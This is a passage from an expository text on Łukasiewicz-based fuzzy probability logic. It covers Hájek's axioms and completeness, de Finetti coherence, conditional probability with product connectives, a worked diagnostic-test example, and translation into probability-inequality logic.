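- (Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ)) → Pψ has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The roundabout form is necessary because Łukasiewicz addition stops at 1, so we must subtract before we add. If we started with Pφ ⊕ Pψ, we would get 1 instead of 1.1, and subtracting 0.3 would leave 0.7 instead of 0.8. Flaminio, Godo and Ugolini (2022), in slides with the same title as the 2026 chapter, give an equivalent axiom that shows this order more clearly. It equates P(φ ∨ ψ) with Pφ ⊕ (Pψ ⊖ P(φ ∧ ψ)), where x ⊖ y is max(0, x − y). In the example, this gives 0.6 + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8.

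A short proof shows the axiom at work. The probability of an event should be the sum of its probability together with a second event and its probability without that event:

Pφ ↔ (P(φ ∧ ψ) ⊕ P(φ ∧ ¬ψ)).

The two cases are α = φ ∧ ψ and β = φ ∧ ¬ψ. Since φ is classically equivalent to α ∨ β, Pφ is equivalent to P(α ∨ β), which is equivalent to (Pα → P(α ∧ β)) → Pβ by FP4. But α ∧ β is a contradiction, so P(α ∧ β) has the value 0, and Pα → 0 is ¬Pα. This leaves ¬Pα → Pβ, which is the definition of Pα ⊕ Pβ. With Anna's original weights, P(heads) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The disjunction has to be strong, since weak disjunction would give 0.4.

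Later versions of the axioms replace FP1 with a rule of necessitation: from φ, infer Pφ. Cintula presents Hájek's 1998 system in this form, with FP2 slightly rearranged and FP3 and FP4 unchanged. The rule applies only to event formulas that we have proved or assumed to hold in every world. For example, if we assume that rain always makes the ground wet, the rule gives P(rain → wet). The rule differs from an implication from φ to Pφ, which would mix the layers and would also be wrong, since an event can occur without having been probable.

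FP3 can also be weakened. Flaminio (2026), in the talk *On Fuzzy Logic, Probability Theory, and Their Cooperation*, assumes only that a contradiction has probability 0, and the full negation law then follows from the other axioms. Since φ ∨ ¬φ is certain, FP4 implies that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to at least 1, and FP2 implies that they add up to at most 1.

### Why the models are exactly the probabilities

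An evaluation gives every atom Pφ a value, written μ(φ). The main theorem of Hájek and colleagues states that the evaluation satisfies FP1 to FP4 if and only if μ is a finitely additive probability on event formulas.

Suppose first that the evaluation satisfies the axioms. We have to derive the conditions in the definition of a probability.

*Tautologies have probability 1.* Every classical tautology has a proof that starts from axioms and uses only modus ponens. FP1 gives the axioms probability 1. If φ and φ → ψ both have probability 1, then FP2 makes Pφ → Pψ fully true, so ψ has probability 1. Hence every line of the proof has probability 1, including the last line, which is the tautology.

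Equivalent formulas have equal probabilities. If φ → ψ is a tautology, it has probability 1. By FP2, Pφ → Pψ is then fully true, which means μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ). If φ and ψ are equivalent, the inequality holds in both directions.

*Contradictions have probability 0.* The negation of a contradiction is a tautology and has probability 1, so FP3 gives the contradiction 0.

*Probabilities add up.* Let a = μ(φ ∨ ψ), b = μ(φ), c = μ(ψ) and d = μ(φ ∧ ψ). Since φ ∧ ψ implies φ, we know that d ≤ b, so Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ) has the value 1 − b + d. FP4 then gives

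a = min(1, 1 − (1 − b + d) + c) = min(1, b + c − d).

The limit of 1 makes no difference, because b + c − d cannot exceed 1. The formula ψ → (φ → (φ ∧ ψ)) is a tautology, so c is at most μ(φ → (φ ∧ ψ)), which by FP2 is at most 1 − b + d. Hence b + c − d ≤ 1, and a = b + c − d. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, d is 0 and a = b + c, as the definition requires.

For the converse, suppose that μ is a probability and give each atom Pφ the value μ(φ). FP1 and FP3 then hold immediately. FP4 is fully true because b + c − d is the probability of φ ∨ ψ and so cannot exceed 1. FP2 is fully true because the probability of φ → ψ is at most 1 − μ(φ) + μ(ψ), the same bound that justified the direct translation.

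Probabilistic completeness now follows. For any theory that contains the four axioms, with or without further assumptions, Pavelka-style completeness implies that the provability degree of a formula is the greatest lower bound of its values over all models of the theory. By the main theorem, these models are probabilities. The provability degree of Pφ is therefore the greatest lower bound of the probability of φ over all measures compatible with the assumptions. The least upper bound is 1 minus the provability degree of P(¬φ).

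### An inference about rain

Suppose that rain has a probability of at least 0.7, and that "if it rains, the ground gets wet" has a probability of at least 0.9. How probable must it be that the ground gets wet? A graded proof has five lines:

1. (P(rain), 0.7), an assumption;
2. (P(rain → wet), 0.9), an assumption;
3. (P(rain → wet) → (P(rain) → P(wet)), 1), by FP2;
4. (P(rain) → P(wet), 0.9), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3, since 0.9 ⊙ 1 = 0.9;
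5. (P(wet), 0.6), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 4, since 0.7 ⊙ 0.9 = 0.6.

So the probability that the ground is wet is at least 0.6. This is the best possible lower bound, because the following measure satisfies both assumptions and makes that probability exactly 0.6.

| World | Weight | rain | rain → wet | wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet ground | 0.6 | true | true | true |
| Rain, dry ground | 0.1 | true | false | false |
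| No rain, dry ground | 0.3 | false | true | false |

Rain has probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the implication has probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The provability degree of P(wet) is therefore exactly 0.6. The assumptions also allow a measure under which rain and wet ground are both certain, so they put no upper bound below 1 on the probability of wet ground.

"Rain → wet" is true in the world without rain, because a classical implication is true whenever its antecedent is false, so the 0.9 includes that world's probability. The conditional probability of wet ground given rain is lower in this model, at 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

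### Finite and infinite theories

The logic also has an ordinary completeness theorem, in which neither formulas nor provability is graded. If T is a finite set of upper-layer formulas, then T proves Φ if and only if Φ is fully true under every probability measure that makes all of T fully true. Hájek proved this in 1998, and it holds with or without truth constants.

Flaminio and colleagues sketch the proof. They replace every atom Pφ with a propositional variable, as in the 1995 version, and add the axioms for P as further assumptions. This turns a question about FP(Ł) into one about Łukasiewicz logic, which is complete for finite sets of assumptions. The axioms for P have infinitely many instances, but T and Φ mention only finitely many basic sentences, and n basic sentences give only 2^(2^n) events up to classical equivalence. For example, "rain" and "wet" give 16. One formula for each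 event is enough, so the set of assumptions stays finite. If Φ doesn't follow from this set, some evaluation in Łukasiewicz logic makes the assumptions fully true but not Φ. By the main theorem, this evaluation is a probability.

Ordinary completeness fails with infinitely many assumptions. Suppose a theory contains the formula r → P(rain) for every rational number r below 1. Only a probability of 1 satisfies all these bounds, so P(rain) is fully true in every model of the theory. But a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the assumptions. If the highest bound it uses is 0.999, then a measure that gives rain a probability of 0.999 satisfies every assumption in the proof without making P(rain) fully true. Hence no proof from the theory establishes P(rain).

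Pavelka-style completeness still holds in this case. The theory proves P(rain) to degree 0.9, to degree 0.99 and so on, so the provability degree is 1, although no single proof establishes that degree. Flaminio and colleagues point out, however, that for finite theories the truth degree is always a rational number and some proof attains it.

One way to restore ordinary completeness is to add an infinitary rule that lets us infer ¬Φ ∨ Ψ once we have Φ → Ψⁿ for every n, where Ψⁿ is the strong conjunction of n copies of Ψ. If Ψ is less than fully true, Ψⁿ is 0 for large enough n, so Φ must also be 0 and ¬Φ is fully true. In the rain example, we can take Φ to be the constant 0.5 and Ψ to be P(rain). The assumptions yield 0.5 → P(rain)ⁿ for every n, so the rule gives 0.5 ∨ P(rain), which is fully true only if P(rain) is. The drawback is that proofs become infinite.

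The alternative is to also allow models with hyperreal truth values, which can be infinitely close to 1 without equaling it. Rain can then have a probability less than 1 but greater than every rational number below 1. P(rain) therefore no longer follows from the assumptions, which agrees with the fact that we cannot prove it from them.

Strict inequalities pose a related problem. Hájek and colleagues remarked in 1995 that it was not obvious how to express that a probability is strictly greater than some number. The connectives of Rational Pavelka Logic are all continuous, so if a formula is fully true for probabilities of 0.71, 0.701, 0.7001 and so on, it is also fully true for 0.7. Adding the connective Δ, which gives 1 to a fully true sentence and 0 to every other, solves this. The formula ¬Δ(Pφ → 0.7) is then fully true exactly when φ has a probability above 0.7. But adding Δ breaks Pavelka-style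 completeness, although completeness for finite theories remains. In the theory with infinitely many bounds on rain, ΔP(rain) has truth degree 1 but provability degree 0.

### Coherent and incoherent degrees of belief

Completeness also gives a logical test for whether an agent's degrees of belief are coherent. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti called an assignment of degrees to events coherent if no set of bets with those degrees as prices would make the agent lose money in every outcome. He proved that an assignment is coherent exactly when some probability measure extends it. By the completeness theorem, an assignment of rational degrees is therefore coherent exactly when the formulas Pφ ↔ r, one for each event φ with degree r, form a consistent theory.

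Suppose Anna gives rain the degree 1/2 and no rain the degree 1/6. She sells a ticket on each at a price equal to its degree, and each ticket pays 1 if its event occurs. She collects 2/3 and must pay out 1. In the logic, her two assumptions contradict FP3.

Flaminio describes the same fact geometrically. An assignment to k events is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and each possible world is a corner of the cube, with coordinates 1 for the events that occur there and 0 for the others. A probability measure is a weighted average of worlds, so the coherent assignments fill the smallest convex body containing these corners. For rain and no rain, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent assignments form the line segment between them. In Łukasiewicz logic, the values of the atoms can be any point in the cube, but in FP(Ł) they must be a point in the convex body. This is why we can't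 freely substitute one atom for another. P(rain) ⊕ P(¬rain) is fully true for every probability, but P(rain) ⊕ P(heads) may not be.

Anna's assignment, (1/2, 1/6), lies off the segment. Since her theory is inconsistent, everything follows from it. Flaminio, Godo and Ugolini propose to weaken the theory just enough to make it consistent, by finding a measure under which the least true assumption is as true as possible. Here the best measure gives rain 2/3 and no rain 1/3, so each assumption is off by 1/6 and has truth value 5/6. If we require each assumption to be only 5/6 true, the probability of rain must lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and that of no rain between 0 and 1/3. The only probabilities that meet both conditions are 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for no rain.

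This repair can weaken more assumptions than necessary. If Anna also gives heads the degree 1/2, the repair allows any degree from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the coin has nothing to do with the conflict. A local version of the procedure finds the smallest conflicting groups of assumptions and weakens only those, which leaves heads at 1/2.

Flaminio and colleagues also consider changing the logic instead of the theory, by requiring a conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise, rather than fully true whenever all the premises are. P(rain) and ¬P(rain) together then no longer imply everything, because both may have the value 0.5. However, modus ponens also fails. If Φ has the value 0.5 and Ψ has the value 0, then Φ → Ψ has the value 0.5, so both premises are half true while the conclusion is completely false.

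### Other logics in the two layers

Little in the completeness proof for finite theories depends on probability. The proof replaces atoms with variables, adds the axioms for the operator and relies on the completeness of the upper logic. Researchers could reuse these steps after changing the measure or one of the logics, and *Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* gives this modularity as a reason to prefer two layers. After choosing a logic for events, we can add different measures to it and translate each measure's axioms into the upper logic.

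Petr Cintula and Carles Noguera turned this practice into a general theory. Their 2013 conference abstract, *Two-layer modal logics*, starts from almost any two logics. The minimal system contains the rules of the lower logic for event formulas, the rules of the upper logic for the formulas above them, and a single rule for the operator: if φ and ψ are equivalent, so are the results of applying the operator to them. Further properties of the operator, such as additivity, are added as rules. A proof then has three parts: reasoning about events, a step up to the operator, and reasoning about the resulting atoms.

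In the models, each world may have its own set of truth values. An event formula determines a function that gives the formula's value in each world, and the measure assigns this function a value in the upper logic. For FP(Ł), the values in the worlds are 0 and 1, so the function picks out a set of worlds. The axioms ensure that the measure is a probability.

*Modal Logics of Uncertainty with Two-Layer Syntax* (Cintula and Noguera 2014) presents the general completeness theorem in two forms. If both logics are complete for infinite sets of assumptions, so is the combined logic. If the upper logic is complete only for finite sets, the combined logic is complete for finite sets, provided that there are only finitely many additional rules and the lower logic is locally finite, meaning that finitely many basic sentences generate only finitely many formulas up to equivalence. The second form covers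 FP(Ł) because classical logic is locally finite, as the count of 16 events illustrates, and Hájek's 1998 theorem follows as a corollary. Infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic is not locally finite, so using it as the lower logic to describe vague events takes more work.

The 2014 framework requires both logics to have an implication with certain basic properties, such as making logically equivalent formulas interchangeable. Cintula and Noguera (2025), in *Two-Layered Modal Logics*, report that newer systems, including one for beliefs based on inconsistent information, do not meet this requirement. They had extended the theory to cover such cases in 2022 but found the result cumbersome. Their new version takes equations between formulas as basic, instead of formulas. They also reverse the order of the proof, first proving completeness for logics with infinitary rules, where they don't need to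 translate atoms into variables, and then deriving the result for ordinary finite proofs.

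## Conditional belief and learning from evidence

To learn from evidence, an agent needs to know how probable one event is given another. FP(Ł) has no atom for this, but it has two other ways to attach a number to the rule "if p then q", both easy to mistake for a conditional probability.

### Three readings of a rule

Suppose that μ gives these weights to the four combinations of p and q:

| | q true | q false |
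|---|---|---|
| p true | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| p false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

So p has probability 0.5 and q has probability 0.4. The rule can then mean:

- "It is probable that if p then q", P(p → q). The classical implication fails only where p is true and q is false, so the value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- "If p is probable, then q is probable", Pp → Pq. The value is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.
- "q is probable given p". The conditional probability μ(q | p) is μ(p ∧ q)/μ(p), which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

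The three numbers differ in how they treat exceptions, the cases of p without q, which have weight 0.2 here. P(p → q) subtracts this weight from 1. The conditional probability first divides it by the probability of p, so it subtracts 0.4. Pp → Pq subtracts 0.2 but then adds 0.1 for the cases of q without p, as if these made up for the exceptions. The conditional probability is therefore never higher than P(p → q), which is never higher than Pp → Pq. The gaps can be wide. For a fair coin and the rule "if heads, then tails", the three values are 0, 0.5 and 1.

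All three agree when p is certain, because the worlds where p is false then have no weight.

### Adding multiplication

No formula of Łukasiewicz logic has the conditional probability as its value. The connectives can only add, subtract and cut off values at 0 and 1, so the graph of any formula consists of flat pieces, whereas the graph of a ratio is curved. The logic can still express some statements about conditional probability. The formula Pφ → (P(φ ∧ ψ) ⊕ P(φ ∧ ψ)) is fully true exactly when μ(φ) is at most twice μ(φ ∧ ψ). If φ has positive probability, this means that the probability of ψ given φ is at least one half. Similar formulas exist for other fixed fractions, but no formula of this kind can express that two events are independent, because independence means that one probability equals the product of two others.

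In 1995 Hájek and colleagues therefore added a connective for multiplication to Rational Pavelka Logic. We can write it as •, so that φ • ψ has the value xy. Its axioms make it monotone and fix the products of constants, so that 0.5 • 0.4, for example, is equivalent to 0.2. To express that the probability of ψ given φ is at least α, they rewrote the ratio as a product:

(α • Pφ) → P(φ ∧ ψ).

This formula is fully true exactly when α times μ(φ) is at most μ(φ ∧ ψ). In the example above, it is fully true for α = 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplication is continuous, so Pavelka-style completeness still holds. Hájek and colleagues used this completeness to prove a result for any theory T that contains the axioms for probability and multiplication and in which Pφ has a provability degree above 0. The formula has provability degree 1 in T if and only if every probability measure that satisfies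 T makes the probability of ψ given φ at least α.

The theorem requires a degree of 1, and a lower degree can be misleading. Suppose that φ has probability 0.01 and that ψ never occurs together with φ. With α = 0.9, the formula has the value 1 − 0.009 + 0 = 0.991, although the conditional probability is 0. When φ is improbable, the formula is almost fully true regardless of ψ.

Multiplication also lets us state that φ and ψ are independent given χ:

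(P(φ ∧ ψ ∧ χ) • Pχ) ↔ (P(φ ∧ χ) • P(ψ ∧ χ)).

Dividing both sides by the square of μ(χ) gives the familiar condition that the probability of φ ∧ ψ given χ is the product of the probabilities of φ and ψ given χ. Hájek and colleagues added a second formula with ¬χ in place of χ, so that φ and ψ are independent whether we learn that χ is true or that it is false.

### Division and events of probability zero

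A formula whose truth value is the conditional probability itself would be simpler. Such a formula needs a connective for division, the product implication φ →Π ψ. If φ and ψ have truth values x and y, the implication has the value 1 when x ≤ y and y/x otherwise. Since φ ∧ ψ is never more probable than φ, the formula Pφ →Π P(φ ∧ ψ) has the value μ(φ ∧ ψ)/μ(φ) whenever φ has positive probability.

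If φ has probability 0, so do φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ, and the formula has the value 1 for both ψ and ¬ψ. Both are then certain given φ, which no probability measure allows.

Division is also discontinuous at zero. The formula Pφ →Π 0 has the value 0 whenever φ has positive probability, and jumps to 1 when the probability is 0. Hájek and colleagues noted that this rules out a Pavelka-style completeness theorem, for the same reason as the connective Δ in the previous section. The assumptions Pφ → 1/n, for every positive integer n, together force the probability of φ to be 0, so Pφ →Π 0 has truth degree 1. Its provability degree is 0, because any finite number of these assumptions is consistent with φ having a small positive probability.

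In fact, division lets us define Δ, since ¬φ →Π 0 always has the same value as Δφ.

Later work proved ordinary completeness for finite theories instead of Pavelka-style completeness. It is based on ŁΠ½, a logic that Esteva, Godo and Montagna published in 2001. ŁΠ½ has the Łukasiewicz implication, multiplication, division and a constant for ½. Its axioms are those of Łukasiewicz logic and product logic (the logic of multiplication and division), plus a few that connect the two, such as the distributivity of multiplication over subtraction. The constant needs only one axiom, ½ ↔ ¬½, and every other rational constant is then definable. For example, ½ • ½ is ¼, ¼ ⊕ ½ is ¾, and ¾ →Π ¼ is ⅓.

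Godo, Esteva and Hájek had already used these connectives in 2000, in a logic of probability called FP(ŁΠ). It keeps the two layers and the axioms for P, and treats "φ given ψ is probable" as an abbreviation for Pψ →Π P(φ ∧ ψ). The logic is complete for finite theories. We can still rely on the abbreviation only if ψ has positive probability, but we can assume this explicitly with the formula ¬Δ¬Pψ.

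### Conditional probability as a basic notion

Events of probability 0 can happen. If we choose a point at random between 0 and 1, every point has probability 0. Suppose we learn that the point is either 0.2 or 0.7. It would be natural to give each a probability of one half, but the ratio that defines conditional probability is 0/0, and FP(ŁΠ) assigns each point the value 1.

One remedy is to allow infinitely small probabilities and reserve 0 for impossible events, and Flaminio and Montagna built a fuzzy logic on this older idea. Godo and Marchioni (2006), in *Coherent conditional probability in a fuzzy logic setting*, instead follow de Finetti and others in taking conditional probability as basic. The atoms of their logic have the form P(φ | χ), where χ is any event formula that is not a contradiction. The upper layer is ŁΠ½, and there are five axioms for P:

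- FCP1: P(φ → ψ | χ) → (P(φ | χ) → P(ψ | χ));
- FCP2: P(¬φ | χ) ↔ ¬P(φ | χ);
- FCP3: P(φ ∨ ψ | χ) ↔ ((P(φ | χ) → P(φ ∧ ψ | χ)) → P(ψ | χ));
- FCP4: P(φ ∧ ψ | χ) ↔ (P(ψ | φ ∧ χ) • P(φ | χ));
- FCP5: P(χ | χ).

The first three axioms come from FP(Ł), with a condition added throughout. Together with a rule that makes theorems certain under every condition, they ensure that P( · | χ) is a probability for each χ. FCP5 makes each condition certain given itself. Another rule lets us replace a condition with an equivalent one.

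FCP4 takes the place of the ratio definition of conditional probability. The unconditional probability of φ, still written Pφ, is its probability given a tautology. If χ is a tautology, FCP4 becomes P(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (P(ψ | φ) • Pφ). When φ has positive probability, P(ψ | φ) must therefore equal the usual ratio. When φ has probability 0, both sides are 0 for any value of P(ψ | φ), so P(ψ | φ) can be one half, as in the example of the two points.

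This freedom is useful for rules with exceptions. Godo and Marchioni read P(φ | χ), taken as fully true, as the default "if χ, then normally φ", and they prove that such defaults obey system P, a standard set of laws for default reasoning. Suppose that birds normally fly, that penguins normally don't, and that all penguins are birds. By FCP4, the probability that a bird is a penguin must then be 0. Penguins are still possible, and if we learn that a bird is a penguin, we can conclude that it doesn't fly. If we used the ratio instead, we would conclude both that it flies and that it doesn't.

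Godo and Marchioni also allow ordinary event formulas as assumptions, so that a theory can include facts such as "all penguins are birds". If we assume ¬p, the rule that makes known facts certain would give P(¬p | p), which contradicts P(p | p). They therefore block the rule for conditions that the assumed facts exclude. With this restriction, the logic is complete for finite theories.

An assignment of degrees to conditional events is coherent in de Finetti's sense if some conditional probability extends it. As with unconditional probability, an assignment of finitely many rational degrees is coherent exactly when the formulas P(φ | χ) ↔ r, together with the known logical relations between the events, are consistent in the logic. The same holds if the agent gives only a lower and an upper bound for each degree.

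In Godo and Marchioni's example, you phone your friend Sally on her mobile. You assign a probability of 0.9 to her hearing the phone if she is in, and 0.7 to her being out with the phone left at home if she doesn't answer. You also know that she can't answer without hearing the phone, and that she can't hear it if she is out and it is at home. The logic uses the first fact and the 0.9 to prove that she answers with probability at most 0.9 if she is in. It uses the second fact and the 0.7 to prove that, if she doesn't answer, the probability that she heard the phone is at most 0.3.

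In all these logics, the vertical bar is part of the operator P, so we cannot combine conditionals inside P. Treating conditionals as ordinary events would not be enough, because the probability of an event is a sum of the weights of worlds, while a conditional probability is a ratio of such sums. Flaminio and Godo's *A fuzzy probability logic for compound conditionals* solves this problem by evaluating conditionals in sequences of worlds. "q given p" is true in a sequence if q is true in the first world where p is true. In the example with four worlds, if we draw the worlds one after another without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights, q is true in the first world drawn where p is true with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, which is the conditional probability. Conditionals are then events in a larger space, so P can apply to compounds such as "q given p, and s given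 r".

### A positive test

Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it, and also gives a positive result for 5% of those who don't. How probable is the disease given a positive result? Let D stand for "the patient has the disease" and T for "the test is positive". In Godo and Marchioni's logic, the assumptions are PD ↔ 0.01, P(T | D) ↔ 0.9 and P(T | ¬D) ↔ 0.05. The derivation has four steps:

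1. By FCP4, P(D ∧ T) has the value 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
2. By FCP2, P(¬D) has the value 0.99, so by FCP4, P(¬D ∧ T) has the value 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495.
3. By FCP3, PT has the value 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585.
4. By FCP4 again, P(D ∧ T) is equivalent to P(D | T) • PT, so P(D | T) has the value 0.009/0.0585 = 2/13, or about 15%.

In a group of 10,000 people, the test would be positive for 90 of the 100 who are ill and for 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Someone who overlooks how rare the disease is might put the probability of illness after a positive test at 90%. Adding P(D | T) ↔ 0.9 to the assumptions makes the theory inconsistent, so these degrees of belief are incoherent. If we know only that the disease affects between 1% and 2% of the population, the same steps give a probability between about 15% and 27%.

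The other two readings of "if the test is positive, the patient has the disease" give misleadingly high values here. P(T → D) has the value 1 − 0.0495 = 0.9505, and PT → PD has the value 1 − 0.0585 + 0.01 = 0.9515. An expert system could therefore contain this rule with a weight of 0.95, which is correct on either reading, even though 85% of the patients with a positive test are healthy. Both values are high mainly because positive tests are rare.

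The formulas for independence matter when a second test with the same error rates is also positive. If the two results are independent both given D and given ¬D, the probability of the disease after two positive results is 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.002475), or about 77%. Without this assumption, the logic implies only that the probability lies between 14% and 100%. At 14%, the second test repeats every false alarm of the first, while at 100%, the two tests never both give a false alarm for the same person.

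Sometimes the evidence is itself a frequency, and we want to explain it. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, define an explanation as a statement about probabilities that is consistent with what we know and implies what we observed. In their example, at least 20% of the days in a town were both cold and rainy. We also know three other things:

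- Days that were cold or rainy were twice as common as days that were both sunny and warm.
- Cold days were 1.5 times as common as warm days.
- Rainy days were more common than sunny days.

One possible explanation is that 30% of days were sunny, 40% were warm and 30% were both. In that case 60% of days were cold and 60% were cold or rainy, so practically all rainy days were cold. Since more than 30% of days were rainy, more than 30% were both cold and rainy.

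### Changing the measure

Now suppose that the patient's test comes back positive. On the traditional account, an agent who learns T should replace her measure μ with the measure that gives each φ the value μ(φ | T). Her degree of belief in D then rises from 0.01 to 2/13. We can prove in the logic that P(D | T) has the value 2/13, but the proof doesn't replace μ. Every formula concerns a single measure, so PD still has the value 0.01 after the proof.

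We can't fix this by adding what the agent has learned to the theory. After the result, she is certain of T, so we would naturally add PT. But the theory already proves that PT has the value 0.0585, so adding PT makes it inconsistent. More generally, adding assumptions in this logic never removes a conclusion, while an agent who learns something has to give up some of her old degrees of belief. We have to write a new theory in which PD has the value 2/13, and the logic doesn't require us to choose that number. Coherence in de Finetti's sense concerns the degrees that an agent holds at one time. If her degree of belief in D given T is 2/13 today, and her degree of belief in D is 0.5 tomorrow, after she sees the positive result, her theory can be consistent on both days.

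Hájek and Harmancová had faced a version of this problem in 1994, because their rules for expert systems only compared unconditional probabilities. They suggested treating a knowledge base as describing several measures, one conditioned on each piece of evidence that its users expect. All of these measures must satisfy the rules, but a particular measure may satisfy more than the rules require. For instance, it may make p certain if the evidence implies p. Entering data about a patient then amounts to narrowing down the measures.

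This makes the rules much stronger. If "the test is positive" is among the expected pieces of evidence, the rule PT → PD must hold under a measure that makes T certain. Under that measure its value is 2/13, so we can no longer give it a weight of 0.95. However, the expected evidence cannot include every event. Suppose the knowledge base contains Pp → Pq with the weight 0.9, so that q is at most 0.1 less probable than p under every measure. Evidence that implies p and ¬q would make p certain and q impossible, so it cannot be among the expected evidence, even if it has a positive probability. Hájek and Harmancová offered this way of reading knowledge bases, without recommending it, as one possibility for those who want the truth values of basic sentences to be their probabilities.

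More recent logics include several probability measures in one model. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) gives each state of a model its own measure and uses modal operators for the actions that lead from one state to another. In the paper's example, a robot fetching an item from a warehouse finds the correct one with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Switching on the light raises the probability because it leads to a state with a different measure. The model supplies both measures, and no axiom requires the second to come from the first by conditioning.

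Their language, which is based on ŁΠ½, can nevertheless express such a requirement. Let a be the action of observing φ, with only one possible outcome, and let [a]Pψ be the probability of ψ after a. If φ had positive probability before a, the formula (Pφ →Π P(φ ∧ ψ)) ↔ [a]Pψ is fully true exactly when the new probability of ψ equals its old probability given φ. To make the agent learn by conditioning, one has to add this formula as an assumption for each ψ.

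## Translation into the logic of probability inequalities

The better-known formal logic of probability, presented in Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (full version 1990), has only two truth values and puts the numbers into the statements. "The probability of rain is at least 0.7" is then an ordinary sentence, true under some probability measures and false under others. If we add one connective to FP(Ł), we can translate between the two logics in both directions without changing what follows from what.

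### Inequalities as statements

A basic statement of the probability-inequality logic has the form

a₁μ(φ₁) + … + aₙμ(φₙ) ≥ c,

where φ₁ to φₙ are event formulas and the other letters stand for integers, which may be negative. For example, μ(rain) − 2μ(snow) ≥ 0 means that rain is at least twice as probable as snow. Integers are enough to express fractions, by what Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014), describe as the standard trick of clearing the denominator. To state that rain has a probability of at least 0.7, we write 10μ(rain) ≥ 7. Classical connectives combine the basic statements, so "less than 0.7" is the negation of "at least 0.7".

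This language also has two layers, with classical logic in both. Baldi and colleagues point out that we can regard every inequality as an operator on the events in it, which gives the language infinitely many operators. FP(Ł) has only the operator P and uses its connectives to express the arithmetic. The two logics have the same models.

Fagin and colleagues described their logic as essentially a formalisation of earlier work by Nils Nilsson, who in 1986 had given a procedure for calculating bounds on the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of its premises. Besides the axioms of classical logic, they use three axioms and a rule for probability:

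- μ(φ) ≥ 0;
- μ(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a tautology;
- μ(φ ∧ ψ) + μ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = μ(φ);
- from φ ↔ ψ, infer μ(φ) = μ(ψ).

The third axiom is additivity, in the form we derived earlier from FP4 in FP(Ł). Seven more axiom schemes cover the algebra of inequalities, such as adding two inequalities, multiplying one by a positive integer, or reordering its terms. The system is complete for finite sets of assumptions.

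The earlier inference about rain shows how such a proof differs from a graded one. In decimals, for readability, it runs:

1. μ(rain) ≥ 0.7, an assumption;
2. μ(rain → wet) ≥ 0.9, an assumption;
3. μ(rain ∧ ¬wet) ≤ 0.1, from line 2, because this event is the negation of rain → wet;
4. μ(rain ∧ wet) ≥ 0.6, from lines 1 and 3 by additivity;
5. μ(wet) ≥ 0.6, from line 4, by additivity and because μ(wet ∧ ¬rain) is not negative.

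The bound is the same as before. In the graded proof we applied modus ponens twice, whereas here we split events into cases and calculate with their probabilities. Each of the last three lines abbreviates several uses of the algebraic axioms.

### From inequalities to formulas

In 2020, Baldi and colleagues proved that translations in both directions preserve entailment. The translations depend on a correspondence between Łukasiewicz formulas and functions. A formula with n atoms defines a function from the values of those atoms to the value of the formula. Since the connectives only add, subtract and cut off results at 0 and 1, this function is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, each of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b with integer coefficients. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that, conversely, every continuous function of this kind with values between 0 and 1 is defined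 by some Łukasiewicz formula. An algorithm can find the formula.

To translate the inequality a₁μ(φ₁) + … + aₙμ(φₙ) ≥ c, we take the linear function

f = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − c + 1,

which is at least 1 exactly when the inequality holds. We then cut it off at 0 and 1. By McNaughton's theorem, the result is the function of some formula, and we replace the variables of that formula by the atoms Pφ₁ to Pφₙ. The formula is fully true exactly when the inequality holds. Finally, we put Δ in front of it.

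The statement that μ(p) + μ(q) is at least 1 translates into the formula Pp ⊕ Pq, because f is x + y − 1 + 1, or x + y, and cutting this off at 1 gives strong disjunction. If p has probability 0.6 and q has probability 0.5, the formula is fully true. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the inequality is false but the formula has the value 0.8, which adding Δ changes to 0.

For the statement that μ(p) is at least 0.7, the formula 0.7 → Pp, which uses a truth constant, is more readable than the one the algorithm gives. If μ(p) is 0.6, the value of 0.7 → Pp is 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is one minus the shortfall of 0.1. The inequality is false in this case, so Δ(0.7 → Pp) has the value 0.

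Δ makes no difference when we assume or assert an inequality on its own, because a formula is fully true exactly when the same formula preceded by Δ is fully true. It can matter when the inequality is part of a longer statement, such as "if μ(p) is at least 0.7, then μ(q) is at least 0.5". Suppose μ(p) is 0.6 and μ(q) is 0.3. In two-valued logic the statement is true, since its antecedent is false. Without Δ, the antecedent has the value 0.9 and the consequent 0.8, so the implication has the value 0.9 and is not fully true. With Δ in front of both parts, each has the value 0, so the implication has the value 1.

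A formula that begins with Δ takes only the values 0 and 1, and on these values the Łukasiewicz connectives agree with the classical ones. So once we put Δ in front of the translation of each basic inequality, we can keep the rest of the statement as it is. The original and its translation are true in exactly the same models, so a conclusion follows from some assumptions in one logic if and only if its translation follows from their translations in the other.

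Instead of the truth constant, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár use a new basic sentence q and assume that nine copies of Pq, joined by ⊕, are equivalent to ¬Pq. Pq must then have the value 0.1, so seven copies joined by ⊕ have the value 0.7.

### From formulas to inequalities

For the reverse direction, consider (Pψ ⊕ Pψ) → Pφ, which we met as an imperfect way to express that φ is at least twice as probable as ψ. Its translation is

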